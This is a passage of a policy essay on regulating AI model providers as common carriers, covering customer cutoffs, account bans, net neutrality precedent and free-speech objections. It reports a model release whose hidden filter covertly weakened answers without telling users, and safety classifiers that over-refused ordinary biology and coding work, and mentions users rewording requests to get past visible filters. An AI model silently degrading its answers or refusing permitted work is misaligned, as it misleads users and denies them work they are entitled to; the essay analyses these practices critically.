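The ban on favoritism during shortages is more useful, because providers do run short. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen more like eightyfold. A month earlier, Anthropic had restricted subscribers' use of outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying the company was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". Anthropic soon allowed the tools again but put them on a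 separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Charging for heavy use is easier to defend than blocking it, but a provider that meters only other companies' tools should have to show that those tools cost more to serve than its own.

Providers would also have to post their prices, their rules on quality and priority, and their "policies related to denial of service" on a public web page. The result would resemble a tariff but would be weaker, since the draft doesn't expressly bind a provider to what it posts. It also doesn't require the provider to tell a refused customer which policy it applied. A provider can safely disclose that it refuses companies on sanctions lists, but publishing the exact threshold of a fraud detector would help fraudsters avoid detection.

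The definitions cover far more than the leading AI companies. A "foundation model" is, roughly, any AI component that uses computational or statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which includes spam filters. The definitions also set no minimum size for the provider. For enforcement, Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private parties. The choice matters because few agencies could decide a contested case in the six weeks that Windsurf's trouble lasted. Unless a court could quickly order the provider to keep supplying the customer during the case, the law would mostly offer compensation afterwards.

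The authors considered routes that do not need Congress, including an FTC rule, antitrust lawsuits and voluntary promises. They expect a rule to be challenged in court, lawsuits to address one company at a time, and promises to achieve little. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans some favoritism by large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

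### Four customers the provider turns away

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. They are probably right, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI is not in the same position as other customers. AI companies commonly keep rival labs from using their models, with good reason, since a rival can train its own model on the answers.

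The facts don't support that argument very well. Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of misusing Claude, and OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf. Anthropic also let Windsurf's users keep sending requests through the product with their own keys, so Claude's answers still passed through it. The capacity argument is similarly weak, because a shortage could justify smaller allotments for everyone but does not explain why one willing buyer should lose nearly all of its capacity.

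Anthropic later treated another customer in a similar position differently. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, another coding tool. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, and the market research firm IDC (2026) suggests that this may reflect the value of SpaceX's computing power. Anthropic had announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* a partnership to use that power. Anthropic can't easily claim that a rival lab's ownership disqualified one coding tool while it supplies another that a rival lab owns. Under the draft law, SpaceX would also count as a partner that Anthropic must not favor in a shortage.

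OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, and gave a better reason. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Elon Musk's businesses had broken its contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated its terms. Unlike rivalry alone, a new owner's past conduct bears on the risk of misuse. But Cursor had been a customer for nearly four years, and OpenAI named no violation by Cursor itself.

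OpenAI let its November deadline pass without cutting Cursor off. In December, the companies agreed to continue, with stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models' outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). If a contract could deal with the risk at Cursor, a regulator might reasonably have asked Anthropic to try one with Windsurf.

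Suppose a provider suspects fraud and bans an account because its payment card is linked to a batch of stolen cards. The similarly situated customers are others with the same warning signs. If the provider bans all of them, it has not discriminated. If it bans small customers automatically but telephones large ones first, it needs a reason, and the cost of the calls might be good enough. A harder problem is that the draft gives a wrongly suspected customer no way to clear its name short of legal action.

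Suppose a university laboratory asks lawful questions about a virus, but the answers would also help someone make the virus more dangerous. The provider's safety classifier blocks such questions for everyone, so the laboratory can't point to a similar customer who gets an answer, and the draft law does not help it. Under a true duty to serve, the laboratory would have a much better case, since its request is lawful, it is willing to pay, and a court could find the request reasonable.

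The outcome changes if the provider lets its own researchers, or a drug company it has invested in, use the model without the filter. The laboratory could then ask why equally qualified scientists get answers that its own scientists are refused. The provider would need to show that the laboratory poses a greater risk, for example because the other site has better security.

If a provider offers a model that is very good at finding software flaws, but only to customers it has vetted, and turns down a small security firm, the firm has a claim because the draft law's main clause covers "version availability". The provider then has to argue that vetted customers form a separate class.

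That argument should usually succeed if the classes reflect actual differences in risk. Telephone companies could charge different rates for press and government messages, and the differences between a hospital's security team and an anonymous buyer matter more. A regulator would still want to know whether anyone can apply, whether the provider's affiliates pass the same checks, and whether applicants get an answer within a reasonable time. A list mostly of the provider's investors and cloud partners would look like an undue preference, and so might a requirement for a security certificate that only large companies can afford. OpenAI's plan to withhold its Astra model from Cursor also rested on trust, but it applied to one named company, not a published class.

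The draft therefore leaves most universal refusals alone but requires providers to justify refusals that depend on who is asking. A provider that blocks dangerous biology questions for everyone would face little legal risk, but one that sets up a vetting program could face a complaint from each applicant it rejects. A cautious company might drop the program, and then the university laboratory would be refused too. Legislators could avoid this by stating that vetted access is lawful if the criteria are public and relate to risk. They would also have to decide whether the same rules apply when the customer is a government, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over lawful uses.

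### The misworded safety exception

The exceptions in subsection (d) of the draft all complete the sentence "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require a covered entity to". Two of them make sense. A provider need not give access to companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on certain government lists, and it need not obstruct compliance with a law, subpoena or warrant. But (d)(3) reads "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", followed by a similar phrase about security incidents. Read literally, it means that the neutrality law does not require providers to protect against malicious activity, which nobody would have thought it required.

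Ramzanali and Rajan evidently meant that providers *may* protect against it. Elsewhere in their report they call for exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* describes the rule in much the same way. Ramzanali and Rajan seem to have put an item that needs the word "prohibit" in a sentence that uses "require". The ban on using customers' information has a similar error. It starts with "A covered company shall not" in a list that already begins with "may not". They offer the text as a blueprint for legislative drafters, so it's fair to expect some drafting errors.

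The mistake might do little harm under the main clause, because banning a fraudster is hardly "unjust or unreasonable". It matters more for the five specific prohibitions. A provider that gave scarce computing power to a partner fighting off a cyberattack would break the rule on shortages, and (d)(3) as written would be no defense.

Simply changing the verb would make the exception too wide. If providers could do anything "to prevent security incidents", Anthropic could have argued that a future OpenAI subsidiary might misuse Claude. The corrected wording would also leave some doubt about the biology filter, since the laboratory is not malicious and its questions are legal. A better clause might read:

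> This section does not prohibit a provider from refusing, limiting or suspending service if it reasonably believes, on evidence it has recorded, that doing so is necessary to prevent fraud, unlawful activity, a security incident or serious physical harm. The provider must apply the same criteria to its own products and affiliates. A customer's competition with the provider is not, by itself, evidence of risk.

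The words "serious physical harm" would cover lawful but dangerous questions. The word "necessary" would push providers toward milder measures where those work, such as the output limits in the Cursor agreement. The last sentence would rule out the reason Kaplan gave for cutting off Windsurf but still let a provider act on evidence that a competitor was copying its model unlawfully.

### Notice, reasons and a chance to object

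Even with that fix, the draft would not require a provider to warn a customer before a cutoff, explain it or hear an appeal. Utility customers often have these protections, for reasons that are clear from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978).

Willie and Mary Craft moved into a former duplex in Memphis in 1972. The house still had two sets of gas and electric meters, and the city's utility began sending them two bills. Over about a year it cut off their service five times for nonpayment. Mary Craft missed work to visit the utility's offices, but nobody there gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her where else to turn. The utility had a procedure for disputed bills, which ran from credit counselors up to its board, but did not mention it in the "final notice" that gave customers four days to pay.

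The Court ruled for the Crafts. Under Tennessee law a utility could end service only for good cause, and failure to pay a genuinely disputed bill was not good cause. Customers therefore had a kind of property in continued service, which a city could not take without due process. The utility had to tell them how to protest and let them take their complaint to an employee who could correct mistakes. The Court considered lawsuits an inadequate substitute, because the sums were usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer and a household can't wait long for heat and light.

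The constitutional part of this ruling would not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Memphis owned its utility, and in 1974 the Court had held that a private utility does not act as the state when it disconnects a customer, even if the state regulates it heavily. But the good-cause rule came from ordinary state law on public utilities, and a legislature could write a similar rule for AI providers.

Windsurf would have benefited from such a rule. It got five days' notice, slightly more than the four days in the Memphis notices, but customers in Memphis could keep their service by paying, while Windsurf was cut off even though it had offered to pay. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks, the most its contract allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the developers who relied on Cursor had never seen that contract. European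 cloud rules let customers switch providers on two months' notice, but they don't protect customers whose provider ends the service, and it is unsettled whether they cover model APIs.

For ordinary account bans, Anthropic provides some of what the Court required in Memphis. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists grounds for a ban, such as repeated violations of the usage policy or opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form, and those on the main subscription plans can also export their data. Anthropic promises to reply "as soon as we can" but sets no deadline.

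According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, or about 3% of appeals. For the previous half-year, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, or about 4%.

These figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 20,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The true number could be lower, because spammers and fraudsters may not bother to appeal, or higher, because some innocent users give up and reviewers may uphold bad decisions.

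In the forum thread *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a user of OpenAI's API described a problem much like the Crafts'. The user reported that the notice had no appeal link, only a suggestion to contact the help center. A single complaint does not establish OpenAI's usual practice, but a notice like that would fail the Memphis test.

Providers could fairly object to giving notice before every ban. An unpaid electricity bill grows slowly, so a utility loses little by waiting four days, but someone using a model to write malware could finish in that time. For suspected fraud or danger, a sensible rule would let the provider suspend the account at once, but require it to give a general reason and have a person review any appeal within a few days. If the account belongs to a software firm with thousands of users, the provider should block only the suspicious user where it can, since suspending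 the whole account would also cut off people like the water company's engineer. Business disputes like Windsurf's are rarely so urgent, so the provider should give notice first, with enough time for the customer to test another model and move its users over.

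## Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 and the net neutrality rules

A provider can also leave a customer's account open but quietly give the customer worse answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a filter that did this to some users, and agreed a day later to replace the filter. Internet companies have similarly degraded their customers' traffic, and the FCC spent two decades trying to regulate the practice through net neutrality rules.

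### The hidden limit

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results and safety disclosures, explains that only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safety classifiers. These screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

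Anthropic handled requests for help with building frontier AI, the most advanced models, differently. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The passage's examples of such requests included designing AI chips and building the systems for large training runs. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic could add instructions to the user's prompt, steer the model by pushing its internal calculations in a chosen direction, or switch in a small set of specially trained parameters. Early prototypes of these limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly in a way that looked like distress, but Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it released.

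Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Out of a billion requests, that is 300,000 deliberately weakened answers. If the affected organizations sent a typical amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send more traffic than a typical customer, so the real share was likely smaller, though still well above 0.03%.

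Researchers found the passage within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8 too. On the API, Anthropic instead blocks a flagged request by default and returns a category of reason, and the developer can choose to have a weaker model answer. The software firm therefore learns what happened, but the water company's engineer learns it only if the firm tells them.

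### Why Anthropic hid it, and why people objected

In an explanation that Willison also quotes, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, a classifier has to cover many nearby wordings, so it wrongly flags more harmless requests. Anthropic could target a hidden limit more narrowly and release the model sooner. It warned that users might see more of these false positives while it refined its visible filters.

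Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but still thinks the decision was a serious mistake. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible filter that triggered ten times as often, or 3 million times per billion requests, because a hidden filter makes far more people suspicious than it affects. Anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning could wonder whether Anthropic had tampered with it.

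Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes that problem from a small business's perspective. Ready trains AI components for a travel app. If Claude gave bad advice about one of them, Ready could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden filter had triggered. Ready adds that ordinary software companies now use techniques that belonged to AI labs five years ago, and that Anthropic had drawn no clear line between the two.

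Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned". He found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent. Anthropic's own risk analysis gives the objection some support, because it includes the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. With the hidden limit in place, a developer who noticed bad answers could not have told whether the model was misbehaving or a filter was working as Anthropic intended.

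In Anthropic's defense, Mowshowitz points out that every AI company suppresses some answers in ways that users can't see. Training makes a model worse at some things, and the company may not know which. A law could hardly require a notice for each of these effects, but it could require one when a provider deliberately changes how the model handles a particular request, since the provider's software records the change.

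### Comcast and BitTorrent

The closest precedent in telecommunications began in 2007, when customers of the cable company Comcast found that they could not share files through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file. Comcast's equipment was sending each computer forged messages that the other had ended the connection. A customer would naturally have blamed the other computer. The Associated Press confirmed the interference by trying to share a copy of the King James Bible.

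Comcast at first denied blocking BitTorrent, then defended the practice as a way to reduce congestion. In 2008 the FCC rejected that defense and ordered Comcast to stop. The agency found that Comcast had interfered even when the network was not congested and even with customers using little capacity, while leaving heavy users of other programs alone. Comcast also had a commercial motive, because people could use BitTorrent to get video without paying for cable television. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024), whose author chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, presumes that this was the real reason. Comcast switched to slowing the heaviest users in congested areas, whatever program they used.

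Anthropic behaved better than Comcast in one respect, because it announced its limit the day it released the model. But in both cases, the customer saw what looked like an ordinary technical failure, and the company had reason to worry about a competitor.

### The net neutrality rules and their fate

The FCC's most complete rules, from 2015, classed internet providers as common carriers. They banned blocking lawful content, throttling (slowing traffic because of its content or the program that sent it), and charging websites for faster delivery. The bans on blocking and throttling had an exception for "reasonable network management". To qualify, a practice had to be "primarily used for and tailored to achieving a legitimate network management purpose", and its justification had to be mainly technical. A provider could drop the traffic of a cyberattack or slow heavy users at busy times, but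 could not slow a rival's video service all day. In 2019, after the FCC repealed the rules, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Massachusetts found that wireless carriers were slowing selected video services at all hours, even when their networks were not overloaded.

The rules also required providers to publish enough accurate information about their traffic management, performance and prices for customers to make informed choices.

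The bans never had a secure legal basis. A federal appeals court overturned the Comcast order in 2010 because the FCC lacked the authority to issue it. The FCC adopted new rules that year, but the same court struck down most of them in 2014 because they imposed carriers' duties on companies the agency did not classify as carriers. The 2015 rules fixed this and survived in court, but a new FCC majority repealed them in 2017. Another majority restored them in April 2024.

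In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the restored rules. It held that internet access is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC cannot treat providers as common carriers. Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's reading of the Act, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. The groups that had defended the rules chose not to appeal to the Supreme Court, so a future FCC can't restore the bans just by voting for them, as the FCC did in 2024.

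In 2018, California passed a net neutrality law that copies the main federal bans. Internet providers sued to stop it and lost. The courts reasoned that if the FCC gives up its power to regulate internet access as common carriage, it also gives up the power to prevent states from doing so. The Sixth Circuit's ruling was about federal authority and left California's law in place.

The Sixth Circuit's decision also weakens any argument that the existing Act covers AI models, because they transform what users send far more than internet access does. Congress would have to pass a new law, or a state could pass its own, as California did for net neutrality.

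The disclosure duty lasted longer than the federal bans. The appeals court left it in place in 2014, and the FCC kept a version when it repealed the other rules in 2017. Disclosure is also cheaper to comply with than the bans, and it doesn't require a regulator to decide which traffic a company must carry or which answers it must give.

Anthropic's hidden limit might have satisfied a duty like this, because the system card described the practice, gave examples and estimated how often it would occur. Software developers found the passage within hours, though a critic could object that one passage in a 319-page document is no help to an ordinary customer. Even the developers could not learn from the card which of their own answers Anthropic had weakened. Internet customers can run a speed test, but there is no equally simple test for one answer from a model, so a disclosure rule for models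 would need to require a notice each time an answer is weakened.

In the notice, the provider could disclose only that it limited the request, which model answered, and a broad category such as biology. Even this helps someone who is probing the filter, as Anthropic feared, but the provider can look for accounts that send the same request in dozens of wordings. A wrongly flagged user also needs a way to complain. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic keeps the model's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its classifiers, so a reviewer could check a disputed case. But Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of this retention.

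### A safety exception for models

Under a ban on blocking and throttling, a model provider would need an exception of its own. A version based on reasonable network management might read:

> A provider may refuse, weaken or reroute a lawful request if it does so primarily to prevent serious harm, if the limit is as narrow as reliable detection allows, and if it tells the user at the time. Protecting the provider's own business does not count as preventing harm.

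The word "lawful" matters because most of the requests that Fable 5's filters catch are legal. The hidden limit would have broken the rules for lack of notice alone. The visible filters do give notice, at least in Anthropic's own apps, so the harder questions are whether their purpose is acceptable and whether they are narrow enough.

#### Biology

The biology filter's purpose is easy to defend. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. The filter also costs Anthropic business, since drug companies would pay for the answers it blocks.

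It is harder to show that the limits were narrow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch. When independent testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. This means that the model refused more than a third of the questions.

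A classifier can also make the opposite error, a false negative, and let through a question whose answer would help someone make a weapon. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but blocks more harmless questions, while a better classifier can reduce both errors. Both are especially hard to avoid in biology because good and bad uses may require the same steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating a toxic part of snake venom.

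Anthropic therefore added a safety margin at launch by blocking some requests that were very likely harmless. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In August 2026 it announced that the new version had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. If the new version classifies those requests correctly, at least about 85% of the old version's biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's own standards.

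Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement doesn't include a false-negative rate. A regulator would need that rate to judge the 85% drop in fallbacks, which is a clear improvement if the classifier misses no more dangerous requests than before, but a bad tradeoff if it misses twice as many. If publishing the rate would help attackers, a provider could report it to the regulator in confidence.

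Was the launch filter as narrow as reliable detection allowed? Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Mowshowitz notes that users who disliked the filters could still choose Opus 4.8, so they lost nothing they already had. These arguments seem persuasive for a short period. The FCC faulted Comcast for interfering with customers who caused no congestion, but the law should tolerate more false positives here because a biological weapon could kill a great many people, while a congested network is a nuisance. False positives should also fall over time. A reasonable rule would let a provider start with a wide filter but require it to publish its progress and justify the filter again after a few months.

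After the August update, the filter still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic offers vetted life scientists a version with looser limits, so the main question left for them is whether the vetting is fair.

#### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity filter also has a sound safety purpose, because Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the water company's engineer, who wants to check pump controllers for a known weakness, would probably trigger it. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal in about 21% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. A customer with this mix of work would have lost most of the new model's improvement over Opus 4.8.

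After the government suspended Fable 5 on June 12, Anthropic added a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1 also allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. But Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it than for the less capable Opus 5, which makes sense if the margin is meant to match the danger.

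Anthropic has a commercial interest here that it lacks in biology. It sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code, suggests repairs, and runs on the less restricted Mythos 5.1. A startup that builds a competing scanner on Fable 5.1 has to work with the stricter filter. Anthropic can fairly answer that a product that only suggests patches for a person to review is harder to misuse than open access to the model. That would probably satisfy the exception as long as the startup could get the same access by accepting the same restrictions. Anthropic was planning a verification program for cybersecurity customers, and how it treated competitors who applied would be good evidence of its motives.

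#### Rival AI development

The filter on frontier AI development is the hardest to judge, because the same restriction serves Anthropic's safety aims and its business. The safety reason in the system card is that Claude might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The card also notes that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and a later section heading calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". After the backlash, an Anthropic spokesperson gave a further reason, saying that the filter keeps foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

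Critics mostly saw the commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Mowshowitz thinks both motives are present and legitimate, since a company shouldn't have to help rivals copy its best product. That is reasonable for an ordinary business, but the net neutrality rules treated carriers differently, and their exception expressly excluded business reasons.

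Because the exception says "primarily," a regulator would have to decide which motive was the main one. It can't directly observe the motives of Anthropic's executives, but it can check whether the filter works as one would expect a safety measure to. If the danger comes from developers with poor safeguards, the filter ought to let careful developers through. But it responds to the subject of a request, so it would treat a rival with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

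A second piece of evidence is that Anthropic does not apply the limit to itself. It uses its own models for frontier research, so its filter slows only others. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai proposed the reverse policy, which would slow the leader by having the company with the best model stop using it for frontier research while everyone else still could. Anthropic could reply that its own safeguards are better, and it may be right, but it is not an impartial judge of that.

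The evidence of harm is also weaker than in biology. Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development is. It found Mythos 5 well below its own engineers at AI research and concluded that it did not reach the company's threshold for dangerous automation of research. Mowshowitz notes the tension between that finding and restricting rivals' use of the same ability. One could defend acting early, because a model that speeds up research might cross the threshold soon. But a company that asks for a safety exception should have to show more than a possibility of harm when the restriction also protects its market.

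On this evidence, the filter probably doesn't qualify for the exception if it applies to all AI developers. The national security reason better supports a narrower restriction, since the government already keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms may not supply. But those companies could get access through other customers' accounts, which is why Mowshowitz considers account bans almost useless against them. Anthropic could address this by checking the identity of developers who want the full model, much as it does for life scientists. Since Anthropic competes with many of the applicants, a government agency or an independent body would have to decide whose safeguards are good enough.

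## Texas's social media law and the speech objection

Internet providers carry other people's data, and few customers mistake it for the company's own opinions. An AI model writes its own answers, however, so a law that forced an AI company to answer could violate the company's freedom of speech. In 2021, Texas passed House Bill 20 (HB 20), which bars the largest social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and the state was sued on similar grounds. A legislature that barred AI models from refusing lawful requests would probably face a similar lawsuit.

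### The common-carrier argument

The idea behind HB 20 owes a good deal to Justice Clarence Thomas. In April 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed a dispute over whether Donald Trump, as president, could block critics on Twitter. Thomas added an opinion, reproduced by vLex, about the platforms' power. He suggested that if concentrated private control over online content is part of the problem, part of the solution may be old doctrines that limit a company's right to exclude people, such as common carriage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms* notes that he did not claim platforms were already common carriers in general. His opinion was not binding, but it gave legislatures an argument to use.

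Texas used it later that year in HB 20, which covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. The legislature declared the largest of them common carriers "by virtue of their market dominance". A platform may not block, ban, remove, demonetize or otherwise discriminate against a post because of its viewpoint. The law exempts unlawful posts, direct incitement to crime, and certain threats of violence. Users and the state's attorney general can sue to make a platform comply, but they can't collect damages.

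In *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2022), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the law, HB 20. Judge Oldham reasoned that it regulates what platforms do and protects what their users say, so it "chills censorship" and not speech. He warned that if companies had a constitutional right to exclude opinions, telephone companies and banks could drop customers who supported the wrong candidate. He offered common carriage only as an additional argument, and neither of the other two judges joined that part.

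The platforms argued that they could not be common carriers because they already chose among posts. Fisher's encyclopedia entry *NetChoice v. Paxton* quotes the opinion, which rejected this argument as "upside down" because it would let any business escape a carrier's duties by violating them. That is a good answer to a railroad that starts turning passengers away, but it is weaker against an AI provider that has published a list of forbidden uses from the start, since that provider never offered to take every request.

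Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, had already blocked most of a similar Florida law. As Ray recounts, it held that platforms are not common carriers and that a state can't "force them to become" ones.

### What the Supreme Court held and what it only said

The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), but its holding was narrow. NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represent the platforms, had challenged each law as a whole, so they had to show that that law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. Neither appeals court had worked out what the laws covered. They might apply to private messages, Gmail's spam filter or customer reviews on Etsy, as well as to Facebook's main feed. All nine justices agreed to throw out both decisions and send the cases back, so the Court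 neither upheld nor struck down either law.

The majority then explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It reasoned that a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts creates an expressive product of its own, much as a newspaper does with its opinion page. The First Amendment protects that product even if the platform accepts nearly everything and excludes only a few messages. Texas wanted a better balance of opinions on the platforms, but the majority said a state may not change a private speaker's choices for that purpose.

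Five justices joined all of this, and a sixth joined part. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called everything beyond the narrow holding nonbinding. He was technically right, but a lower court would be rash to ignore five justices who had explained which mistakes it should not repeat. The platforms, by contrast, overstate the opinion's force in their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), writing that the Court "held unequivocally" that this kind of curation is protected speech.

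The majority said nothing about common carriers, which Alito considered a serious omission. But two of the precedents it relied on help in judging a utility-style AI law. In 1986 the Court ruled that California could not make a private energy utility include a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes. A public utility can therefore still have a right not to carry some messages. But in the 1990s the Court upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, because Congress's aim was to keep those stations in business, not to change the mix of opinions. By that reasoning, Ramzanali and Rajan's draft neutrality law, meant to protect startups from favoritism, has a better chance of being upheld than a law meant to correct a model's politics.

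Ray describes three ways courts could treat a real common carrier's speech rights. They could hold the carrier to the First Amendment as if it were the government, let its duty to serve override its speech rights, or give it the same protection as other businesses. He adds that a legislature can't settle the matter by declaring a business a common carrier, because it could then take away anyone's constitutional rights.

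The Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court later in 2024. In August 2025 the platforms asked that court to strike down HB 20's main provisions, or at least to bar Texas from applying them to curated feeds. By then, Texas had extended the law to require platforms to tell users about its complaint and appeal process. The Supreme Court also sent the Florida case back for the fuller analysis.

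Courts could decide the Texas case without answering the speech question, because the platforms also argue that HB 20 conflicts with Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites when they moderate posts in good faith. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept a different Texas internet law about minors on hold because it conflicted with federal law, and did not rule on the First Amendment (CCIA's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reaffirms Bar on Restrictive Texas Internet Law* (2026)). An AI provider might have more trouble relying on Section 230, since Congress wrote it for websites that host other people's material.

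### Whose speech is a model's answer?

HB 20 doesn't seem to cover chatbots, because it applies to services whose users communicate with each other. Florida's definition is much wider and includes any large "information service" that gives many users access to a server. ChatGPT might fit that definition, but most of the duties Florida imposes concern what users post. A state that wanted to regulate chatbots' refusals would need a new law, and the courts would have to decide whose speech it affected.

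The Supreme Court suggested that the Constitution might let a state regulate Facebook's private messages more freely than its News Feed. Private messaging resembles telephone service, where the company carries callers' words unchanged and nobody thinks it agrees with them. In the News Feed, Facebook displays other people's words but decides which ones appear and in what order.

An AI provider has, in one way, a stronger speech claim than Facebook, because its model composes new sentences. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism. A law against refusals could go further and make an AI provider write such a reply. In 2023 the Court ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites that she objected to. Writing an essay on request seems closer to that case than to any case about a platform.

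The counterargument is that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or even saw them. Justice Barrett raised a similar problem in *Moody*. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that decision. But if they ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine what is hateful, it is less clear that a human being has made an expressive choice. Justice Alito added that even the developers of such tools may not understand the tools' decisions. A chatbot's answer to a question that nobody at the company anticipated is even further from a human choice.

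The model's answer could instead be the user's speech. Someone who has a model polish a letter to a newspaper is using it much like a word processor, and readers will attribute the letter to the person who signs it. On that view, a state could not easily ban the letter, but a duty to serve would be easier to defend, because a provider that refused to help would look more like a telephone company that refused to connect a call.

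A federal trial court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model should count. She allowed the company to argue that its users had a right to receive the words, and she let most of the lawsuit go ahead. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

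The two parts of Conway's ruling would have different effects on a law against refusals. If output is not speech, a state has more freedom both to restrict it and to require it. The users' right to receive information would help a provider resist a ban on certain answers, but it would do little against a law that required more answers, because users would then receive more information. To defeat such a law, a provider would need to show that its own speech was at stake.

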